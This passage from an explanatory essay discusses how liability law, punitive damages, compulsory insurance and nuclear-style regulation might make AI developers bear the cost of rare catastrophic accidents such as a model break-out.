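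The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this. When a smaller accident reaches court, the company would also be charged for the catastrophe it risked. If a break-out had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in that $10 trillion loss, the company would owe an extra $10 billion. This would give companies a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. But the court would need to know the probability, and forecasters' estimates for human-caused epidemics differed by a factor of 200. If the estimate were that much lower, the extra charge would be $50 million. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that such punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For an accident that did $5 million of damage, they would usually be limited to less than $50 million, however large the risk had been.

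Compulsory insurance would at least get someone to inspect the developer before an accident. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that tested persistent agents on machines with a path to the internet, or charge it much more. This should work well for break-ins and data loss, but it would work badly for rare disasters, because insurers have no past claims to base a price on and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

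Nuclear power has the same problem. American law requires the owner of a large reactor to carry $500 million of insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. Together these cover roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides who pays for anything beyond that. The government also licenses reactors, stations inspectors inside them and can order them to shut down, rather than relying on insurance alone to keep them safe.
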